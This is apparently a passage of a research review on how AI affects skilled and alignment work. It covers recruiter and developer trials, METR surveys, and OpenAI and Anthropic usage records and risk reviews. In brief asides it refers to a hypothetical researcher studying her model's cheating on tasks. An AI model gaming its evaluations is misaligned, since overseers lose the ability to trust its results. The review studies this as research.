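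To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and told them to choose candidates only for their mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

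The recruiters took the 85% AI's advice about 74% of the time and the 75% AI's advice about 53% of the time. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% AI spent about 30. This fits the theory that people check a better AI less carefully. However, recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds, so the 75% AI slowed people down much more than the 85% AI sped them up.

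The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence. The group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

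Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions described the two AIs in very similar terms. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", for instance, while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He finds the results on time and effort more credible. He also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed it. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by about 11 points, so their problem looks more like too little reliance than too much.

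Both results make sense given who was better at the task, the human or the AI. The recruiters were worse than the 85% AI at judging mathematical ability from an application, so their judgement often made the result worse. In the brand case, the consultants were better than GPT-4, so more careful checking would probably have helped. The theory assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which is much closer to the consultants' situation than the recruiters'. People using AI often won't know which situation they are in.

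Giving people a worse AI is not an attractive solution in either case. Dell'Acqua does not recommend it, according to *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's later summary of his recruiter experiment. The alternatives it lists include flagging borderline cases as uncertain and having people engage with a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. The experiment tested neither.

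### Whether the frontier is still jagged

The brand case is only one task, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation, and they designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They also chose the shoe assignment because GPT-4 could handle it. The experiment is good evidence that AI can mislead skilled people doing familiar work, but it provides no estimate of how much of a consultant's work falls on each side of the frontier.

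The model is also long out of date. A 2026 model might well identify the crucial point in the interviews, which would put the same assignment inside the frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect such changes, and write that any given task may move inside with a new model. Their finding still matters if newer models have gaps where people don't expect them.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. He compares an AI model's abilities to a bridge. The pylons are what the model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more on longer spans. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way,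 people using AI run into its gaps more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Gans's full model has the same property. It places the AI model's knowledge at random points along a line of possible tasks, and the expected error grows with the length of the gap between neighbouring points. A randomly chosen task falls, on average, in a gap twice as long as the average gap, so the expected error is twice what an evaluator would predict from the average gap. Adding more points reduces the error but leaves the ratio at two.

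The ratio stays the same because Gans represents progress as new knowledge scattered at random over all tasks. Developers who knew where the gaps were could work on those first and make the model more even. Shrinking every gap can also be enough for a particular purpose. For example, someone who can safely cross a span of up to 6 metres had to avoid the original bridge, but can cross the improved one without checking each span.

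Gans's model also shows the value of knowing where an AI is reliable. A person who can see the pylons of the original bridge can use the 2-metre spans and avoid the 8-metre ones. Similarly, a person who knows which tasks an AI does reliably can benefit from it even if it would be too risky to trust on every task. The BCG consultants lacked this knowledge, and Gans shows that learning it from experience can be slow, especially when there are many different kinds of task.

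Tests have found that recent models' abilities are quite uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced all six.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more current test. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four slight variations on the same problem, and every model tried each question six times.

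The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six tries to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four of four tries each. The estimate averaged 86% for the top five models and was 19% for the weakest of the 18. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who had seen it succeed on those three would have had little reason to distrust it on the fourth.

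People's intuition about which questions were hard was a poor guide to where the models would fail. People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and following rules, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. In another 8%, the model overlooked a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and gave the standard answer, or accepted a false premise. These errors are the most similar to GPT-4's failure in the brand case.

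The wrong answers often came without warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the failures the researchers examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge assigned the labels. The researchers didn't measure how often models expressed doubt about correct answers, so it's unclear whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

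*Humanity's First Exam* can't show how common such gaps are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. But most of the 18 models came out later, so the gaps were not confined to the models used to find them. The test also measured models working alone, so it shows that their abilities are still uneven, but not that people using them do worse than people without AI. People working alone got about 91% of the original question in each family right, below the best models' average.

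An AI with higher average accuracy makes fewer errors, but people could catch a smaller share of them. In the simplified version of Dell'Acqua's theory, checking an AI that is right 75% of the time is worthwhile if the burden of checking is less than 25% of the value of a correct decision. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the burden has to be less than 3% of that value. Few thorough checks take so little effort, so people may stop checking even though some errors remain.

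## Trials with software developers

Software development is closer to alignment research than any other job covered by AI trials. The hypothetical researcher who studied her model's cheating spent much of her week writing and running code. Programmers' tools also log who changed what and when, and often who checked it, so researchers can track AI's effects for longer than in most jobs.

### Early trials of code completion

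The biggest company trials tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that now looks primitive. It suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing. Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer each gave it to a random subset of their developers. The experiments took place between 2022 and 2024, according to a trial registry entry by Sida Peng (2024), one of the researchers. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data.

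*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for 4,867 developers and found that those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Results also varied between the companies. Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it, just as new support agents gained more from their chat assistant.

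The "tasks" here were pull requests, and developers can submit more of those without doing more work. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, but the task is often unrealistic. In one experiment that found a 56% speedup, developers wrote a very basic web server. Many programmers had done this before, and the AI had probably seen it often in its training data.

### METR's early-2025 trial

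Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used real tasks but fixed them in advance. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

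Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. On 136 of them, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other 110, they worked without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

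Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer.

The raw gap was 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. That difference alone would make them about 9% longer, and dividing it out leaves 1.34 / 1.094 = 1.22, or 22%. Becker and colleagues made the correction task by task, with this equation:

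log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, F is the forecast of that time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast accounts for the task's difficulty, so β measures the difference AI made. Converting β from logarithms gives a percentage change of e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they thought they had spent 80 minutes with it when they had spent 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

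The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make, and they were still wrong after weeks of using it. In METR's later survey of technical workers, METR staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about this result.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

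Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that this analysis is speculative, because 16 developers are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

One of the five is the developers' optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped. Most carried on because they thought it was helping.

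Another factor is how well the developers knew the code. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had done before, and they found it most useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer who was using Git hooks for the first time estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an AI agent could not do better than him in the specialised part of the code he maintained.

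The projects were also hard for AI to work on. Developers reported that it did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked information that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay because older software depended on them.

The remaining explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the code himself. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

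For nine explanations, the evidence was mixed or missing. Four concern how people used the tools:

- Some developers said that being in an experiment led them to overuse AI, but those who reported using it normally slowed down too.
- Only 44% had used Cursor before. The slowdown didn't shrink over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more experience than that was faster with AI, but he may also have become slower without it.
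- Waiting for the AI annoyed some developers and not others.
- Cursor generated fairly little text for each request, and a more expensive method, such as producing many solutions and picking the best, might have worked better.

The other five concern the work itself. The tasks were shorter than usual, because METR asked developers to split up anything over two hours. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so they may have saved their energy for the ones without AI. They may also have done more than the task required when AI made extras easy, though those who said they did this slowed down less than the others. AI-assisted code needed 15 minutes of changes after review, compared with 9 for code written without AI, but that difference could be chance. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor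 after the trial, which suggests they got something from it. If so, they may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against the last six explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor did not cause the slowdown. Developers in the study rarely broke the rules, and they used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed. The slowdown also appeared among developers who finished every task, in times taken from the screen recordings, and under other statistical methods. The AI models were among the best available at the time.

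This makes a flaw in the experiment an unlikely explanation, but the result covers only experts working on old, complicated code that they knew well, with AI tools from early 2025. The researchers expected AI to help more in small new projects, and thought better models might soon speed up even these developers.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers across 143 repositories, which store projects' code and its history. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

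| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup, although both newer intervals include zero. METR considers the new estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. One reason is that the developers who refused to work without AI were probably those it helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

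Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks that suit it best. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. With AI, all ten would take 7 × 1.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 13.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 31%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only applies to the tasks she submits.

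Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is.

Developers also struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and needs 15 minutes of attention, a developer could reasonably report either figure. Some said they produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation.

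METR notes that these problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, whose experience would reveal the most about where the technology is heading. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

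METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in late November, describes a pilot that avoids the refusals. All participants did the same task with AI, but they were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

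Fine-tuning is routine in alignment research, so this task is closer to the field's work than fixing bugs in open-source software. But the pilot measured the improvement from one model to another, not the benefit of using AI over working without it. It also used a single task with an easily measured goal. The 1.8 can't simply be combined with the earlier results, which came from different people doing different work.

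### Code quality and the burden of review

A trial that stops timing when a change is accepted can't show whether the code causes problems later. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for such problems in 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified the projects from configuration files left by Cursor users and compared how the projects changed with how 1,380 similar ones changed over the same months.

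Projects made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from an automated checker rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and these increases lasted longer than the gain in speed.

Much of this happened because the projects had more code. After accounting for the projects' size and pace, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but the code was about 9% more complex than it would have been without Cursor. They also found that complexity slows later work, but it would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the initial gain, so they suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

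The gain seems to last longer with newer tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that can carry out a series of programming steps on request. Early adopters completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without the tools, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. These engineers chose to adopt early, so other differences between them and their colleagues may account for some of the gain. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and they did not measure code quality.

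*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked output and review at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. By then, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 before the order. The researchers attribute a rise of about 50% to individual developers' use of AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, because it occurred across all developers at once. The company set no limits on AI spending, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

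The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 39% of pull requests at the start but only 21% at the end, and approved about half without comment throughout.

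Despite this, the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty building on code that others had written with AI. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were now looking for problems. The company's records therefore can't rule out an increase in unnoticed errors, especially ones that don't make the software fail.

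### What carries over to research code

Only some of the code that alignment researchers write resembles the projects in METR's first trial. The hypothetical researcher's scoring script is new and short, and she may throw it away in a month. The system her company uses to train models is probably large and old, and full of decisions that only a few colleagues can explain. Early-2025 tools might well have saved her time on the script while slowing down the engineers who maintain the training system. There was a similar contrast at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, where starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

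The 19% slowdown shouldn't be used as an estimate for late 2026. METR's second trial, which probably understates the benefit, points towards a speedup, and models have improved considerably since then. But the reasons for the slowdown may still apply. Experts who already know exactly what to change gain less from a tool that has to work it out, and they still have to read its output.

AI can help a researcher most with a library she has never used, but that is where she is least able to spot a mistake. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that she may also learn less about the library if she hands over the whole task. The open-source developers had years of knowledge of the project and reviewers with strict standards, but an experimental script may be read only by its author and have no agreed description of the correct output. A script that wrongly counts timed-out attempts as honest ones will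 still run and produce a plausible graph.

Researchers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them are weak evidence of the actual savings. The developers in METR's first trial were experts doing familiar work, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may not always overestimate AI, and the developers who refused to join the second trial may have been right about how much it helped them. To learn whether its members are overestimating or underestimating AI's help, a research team would have to time comparable tasks with and without it.

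## Surveys and usage records from researchers and AI companies

Surveys and company usage records cover newer AI models than most trials do, and many of the people in them are AI researchers. But neither has a comparison group. Survey respondents have to estimate what they would have achieved without AI, and usage logs record only work done with it.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI coding agents for only seven months.

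METR was mainly interested in value gain and asked about it in three ways. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, identical except for having no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would still have produced without AI. Someone who thinks AI doubles the value of her work should answer two months, roughly two copies and one half.

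The median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the median speed gain was 3 times. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because a single low-value task can inflate the speed gain. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. She could report working 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website mattered little to her research.

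METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The figure for 2025 matches the forecasts of the developers in METR's first trial, who expected AI to make them about 1.3 times as fast. But AI slowed those developers down, so the match is no evidence that either set of self-reports is accurate.

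Even after the trial, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, the 2x gain they reported for 2026 would shrink to about 1.3x. Nobody knows whether this factor holds for other people, newer tools or questions about value, and METR says it is hard to tell how much surveys overestimate the gains.

### Checks on the answers

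People's answers to the different value questions were only moderately correlated. The questions about months and about the fraction of value should have produced nearly the same gain, but the results differed noticeably, so some of the spread between 1.4 and 2 comes from how the questions were worded.

METR dropped 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers had many problems. Only about a third of respondents triggered none of METR's warnings about answer quality. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Most of the main results stayed about the same under stricter or looser filters, but the median speed gain changed more.

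METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. These checks cast doubt on the highest claims, but they are little help in judging whether someone who answered 2 should have answered 1.5.

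METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's help, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff were more accurate.

The sample is another weakness. METR recruited participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of about $200 each, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people.

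METR also tried a less direct measure, asking how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive most of the benefit when their staff get more done. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away some respondents' AI access for a month, which might make people think harder about the price they name.

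### OpenAI's records of agent use

OpenAI published accounts of its researchers' AI use in September and November 2026. They are based largely on logs, so they depend less on people's memories. According to the September account, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

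OpenAI got this figure by adding up the hours that agents ran and counting every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* works this out as 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday, including agents that other agents had launched. Five agents running for five hours would come to about the same total, whether they solved five problems or all failed at one. The 3.1 therefore measures activity and can't be read as three extra researchers' worth of results.

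Use then grew quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing the November account, reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Part of that increase could come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's task list to sort what the agents wrote. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

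That last result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A research plan may fit on one page, while the code to carry it out fills hundreds. Agents could therefore influence many plans even if planning makes up little of their output.

There is better evidence that agents have replaced some help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. Relying on agents for this help probably saves everyone time, but a colleague fixing a crash might also have noticed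 that the experiment was badly designed, and the records can't show how often that happened.

### How often agents succeed

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

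The November account gives the share of tasks that agents finished without intervention. The Rundown AI reports that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that agents failed on 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of work are technical, and few people would guess from their descriptions that agents are so much better at checking training runs. In the week described earlier, an agent might be better suited to watching the overnight run than to writing the software that serves the model being tested.

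In its September account, OpenAI explains how it judged success up to July. An AI agent classified each task by its outcome and by how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left out of its charts any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Excluding the uncertain tasks could greatly change the success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier finds a clear outcome for 60, of which 30 succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The excluded tasks probably include many fuzzy ones. For example, a researcher who asks an agent whether a lower cheating rate means a more honest model may never get an answer that a classifier could mark right or wrong. An error could also count as a success if the researcher missed it and accepted the result.

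The rise since March doesn't necessarily mean that agents got twice as good. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, as The Rundown AI notes. For example, suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 5% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.05 × 79% + 0.95 × 25% = 28%. If it makes up 40%, the rate is 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

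Real tasks are more varied, and agents almost certainly did improve. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which could hide progress. In OpenAI's September account, researchers handed over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed were enthusiastic about agents but complained about their research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning shoddy AI output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

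OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each remaining person would have to produce 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as much to break even. The answer therefore implies a gain of at least that size, which is within the range of METR's value questions. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up staff in a survey than in practice.

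### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its employees on how much its models help them and reported the answers in system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR. Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack for Claude Mythos, a more powerful model.

The small surveys give imprecise estimates. Even if 16 people were a random sample of the staff, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. Employees' answers to such questions vary widely, so the interval could include both a modest gain and a very large one.

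METR considered its median gain of 2 times for 2026 consistent with the survey in the Opus 4.6 system card. The Mythos poll produced a much higher figure of about 4 times. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this was a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very high answers. If three people report gains of 2, 2 and 16 times, the ordinary average is 6.7, while the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 2 × 16, or 4, which is still twice what two of the three reported. A geometric mean also does not correct an error that everyone shares.

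METR suspects that employees in Anthropic's surveys report a gain in speed by estimating how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which would overstate the gain in value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a different doubt, arguing that a true 4x productivity gain would speed up AI progress far more than Anthropic estimated. It also says that better measurements inside companies would be hard to obtain but feasible.

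Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that its models pose little risk of suddenly accelerating AI research. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Outsiders can't easily check the survey because Anthropic published only a summary, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes.

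Anthropic has since published a task-based index. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The index weights tasks by human working time, so brief decisions count for little, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

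### More activity and more progress

Usage records are good evidence that researchers have adopted AI agents and are giving them a wider range of work. They also track changes from month to month, which surveys capture poorly when they ask people to remember the previous year. But usage records can't show what the researchers would have achieved without agents.

Different measures can give different impressions of the same change. By May 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Winsome Marketing. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets OpenAI's November charts as showing a similar increase in lines of code per contributor. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If the amount of code were a good measure of research, we would expect experiments to have increased much more.

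The difference could have innocent explanations. Researchers may be running bigger or better experiments, or waiting for computing power. OpenAI's September account had reported a record number of experiments per person in August, but noted that available computing power had also grown. The amount of code is a poor measure of output outside AI companies too. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software the firms shipped.

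Researchers also cannot always report how AI affected their judgement, and a survey about time saved would miss that influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that experts usually followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on how to analyse data, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

Companies could add a comparison group without asking anyone to work unaided. They could give a new model to a random half of their researchers a month early, much as METR randomly assigned models in its pilot with Fable 5. This would measure only the newer model's added benefit, and colleagues would share its output, but the estimates would rely much less on guesswork.

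### Companies as judges of their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents whose benefits they are measuring. OpenAI's business essay *The work now within reach* repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays and also discusses how customers spend more as they find more value in the company's products. Both companies also give their staff far more AI than most researchers could afford, so even an accurate result might not apply to a university or a small safety organisation.

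A company that wants to reassure regulators or the public may instead prefer to report that AI is speeding up its research only slightly. Both companies have also published unflattering details, such as the 75% failure rate on inference code. Outsiders would still need the underlying data to know whether the published measures are representative.

METR has had some access of this kind. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared non-public information on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence.

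### Safety teams in the data

None of these surveys or usage records reports separate results for safety or alignment teams. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. METR sorted its respondents by type of job, so an alignment researcher and someone making models more capable could both appear as "researchers". The published averages could therefore combine a large gain for one group with a small gain for the other.

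METR's own staff are the closest the survey has to a separate group of safety researchers. Their low answers might mean that AI helps less with safety research, but the survey can't rule out that they answered low because they are unusually aware that people overestimate AI's help.

OpenAI's logs could provide a better answer, because its classifier already sorts requests by type of task and estimates how often agents succeed. Splitting those results by team would show whether safety researchers delegate different work from other teams and how often they have to step in. The share of each team's tasks with an uncertain outcome would be particularly useful, because if it were much higher for alignment teams, the published success rates would apply to less of their work.

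## Tests of AI agents that carry out research

OpenAI's logs show how often agents finish the tasks that researchers choose to give them. In other experiments, the experimenters choose a whole problem and give it to a research agent, an AI system that plans and carries out research steps with little human help. Two of these experiments were on alignment research.

### How these tests differ from workplace trials

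Unlike workplace trials, tests of research agents compare the agents' results with results that people reached separately, often with less time or fewer attempts than the agents had. None of the tests below randomly assigned problems to people or agents, so some of the difference in results may come from the conditions each worked under.

The tests also differ from METR's pilot with Fable 5, which measured a speed gain for people working alongside the AI. A test of agents working alone shows whether they can solve a problem, but not how much time a researcher would save by handing it over. Suppose a project would take a researcher 40 hours. Agents can do it overnight, but she needs 15 hours to set up a reliable test for them and 10 more to check their work, so she saves 15 hours.

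### Training a strong model with a weak one

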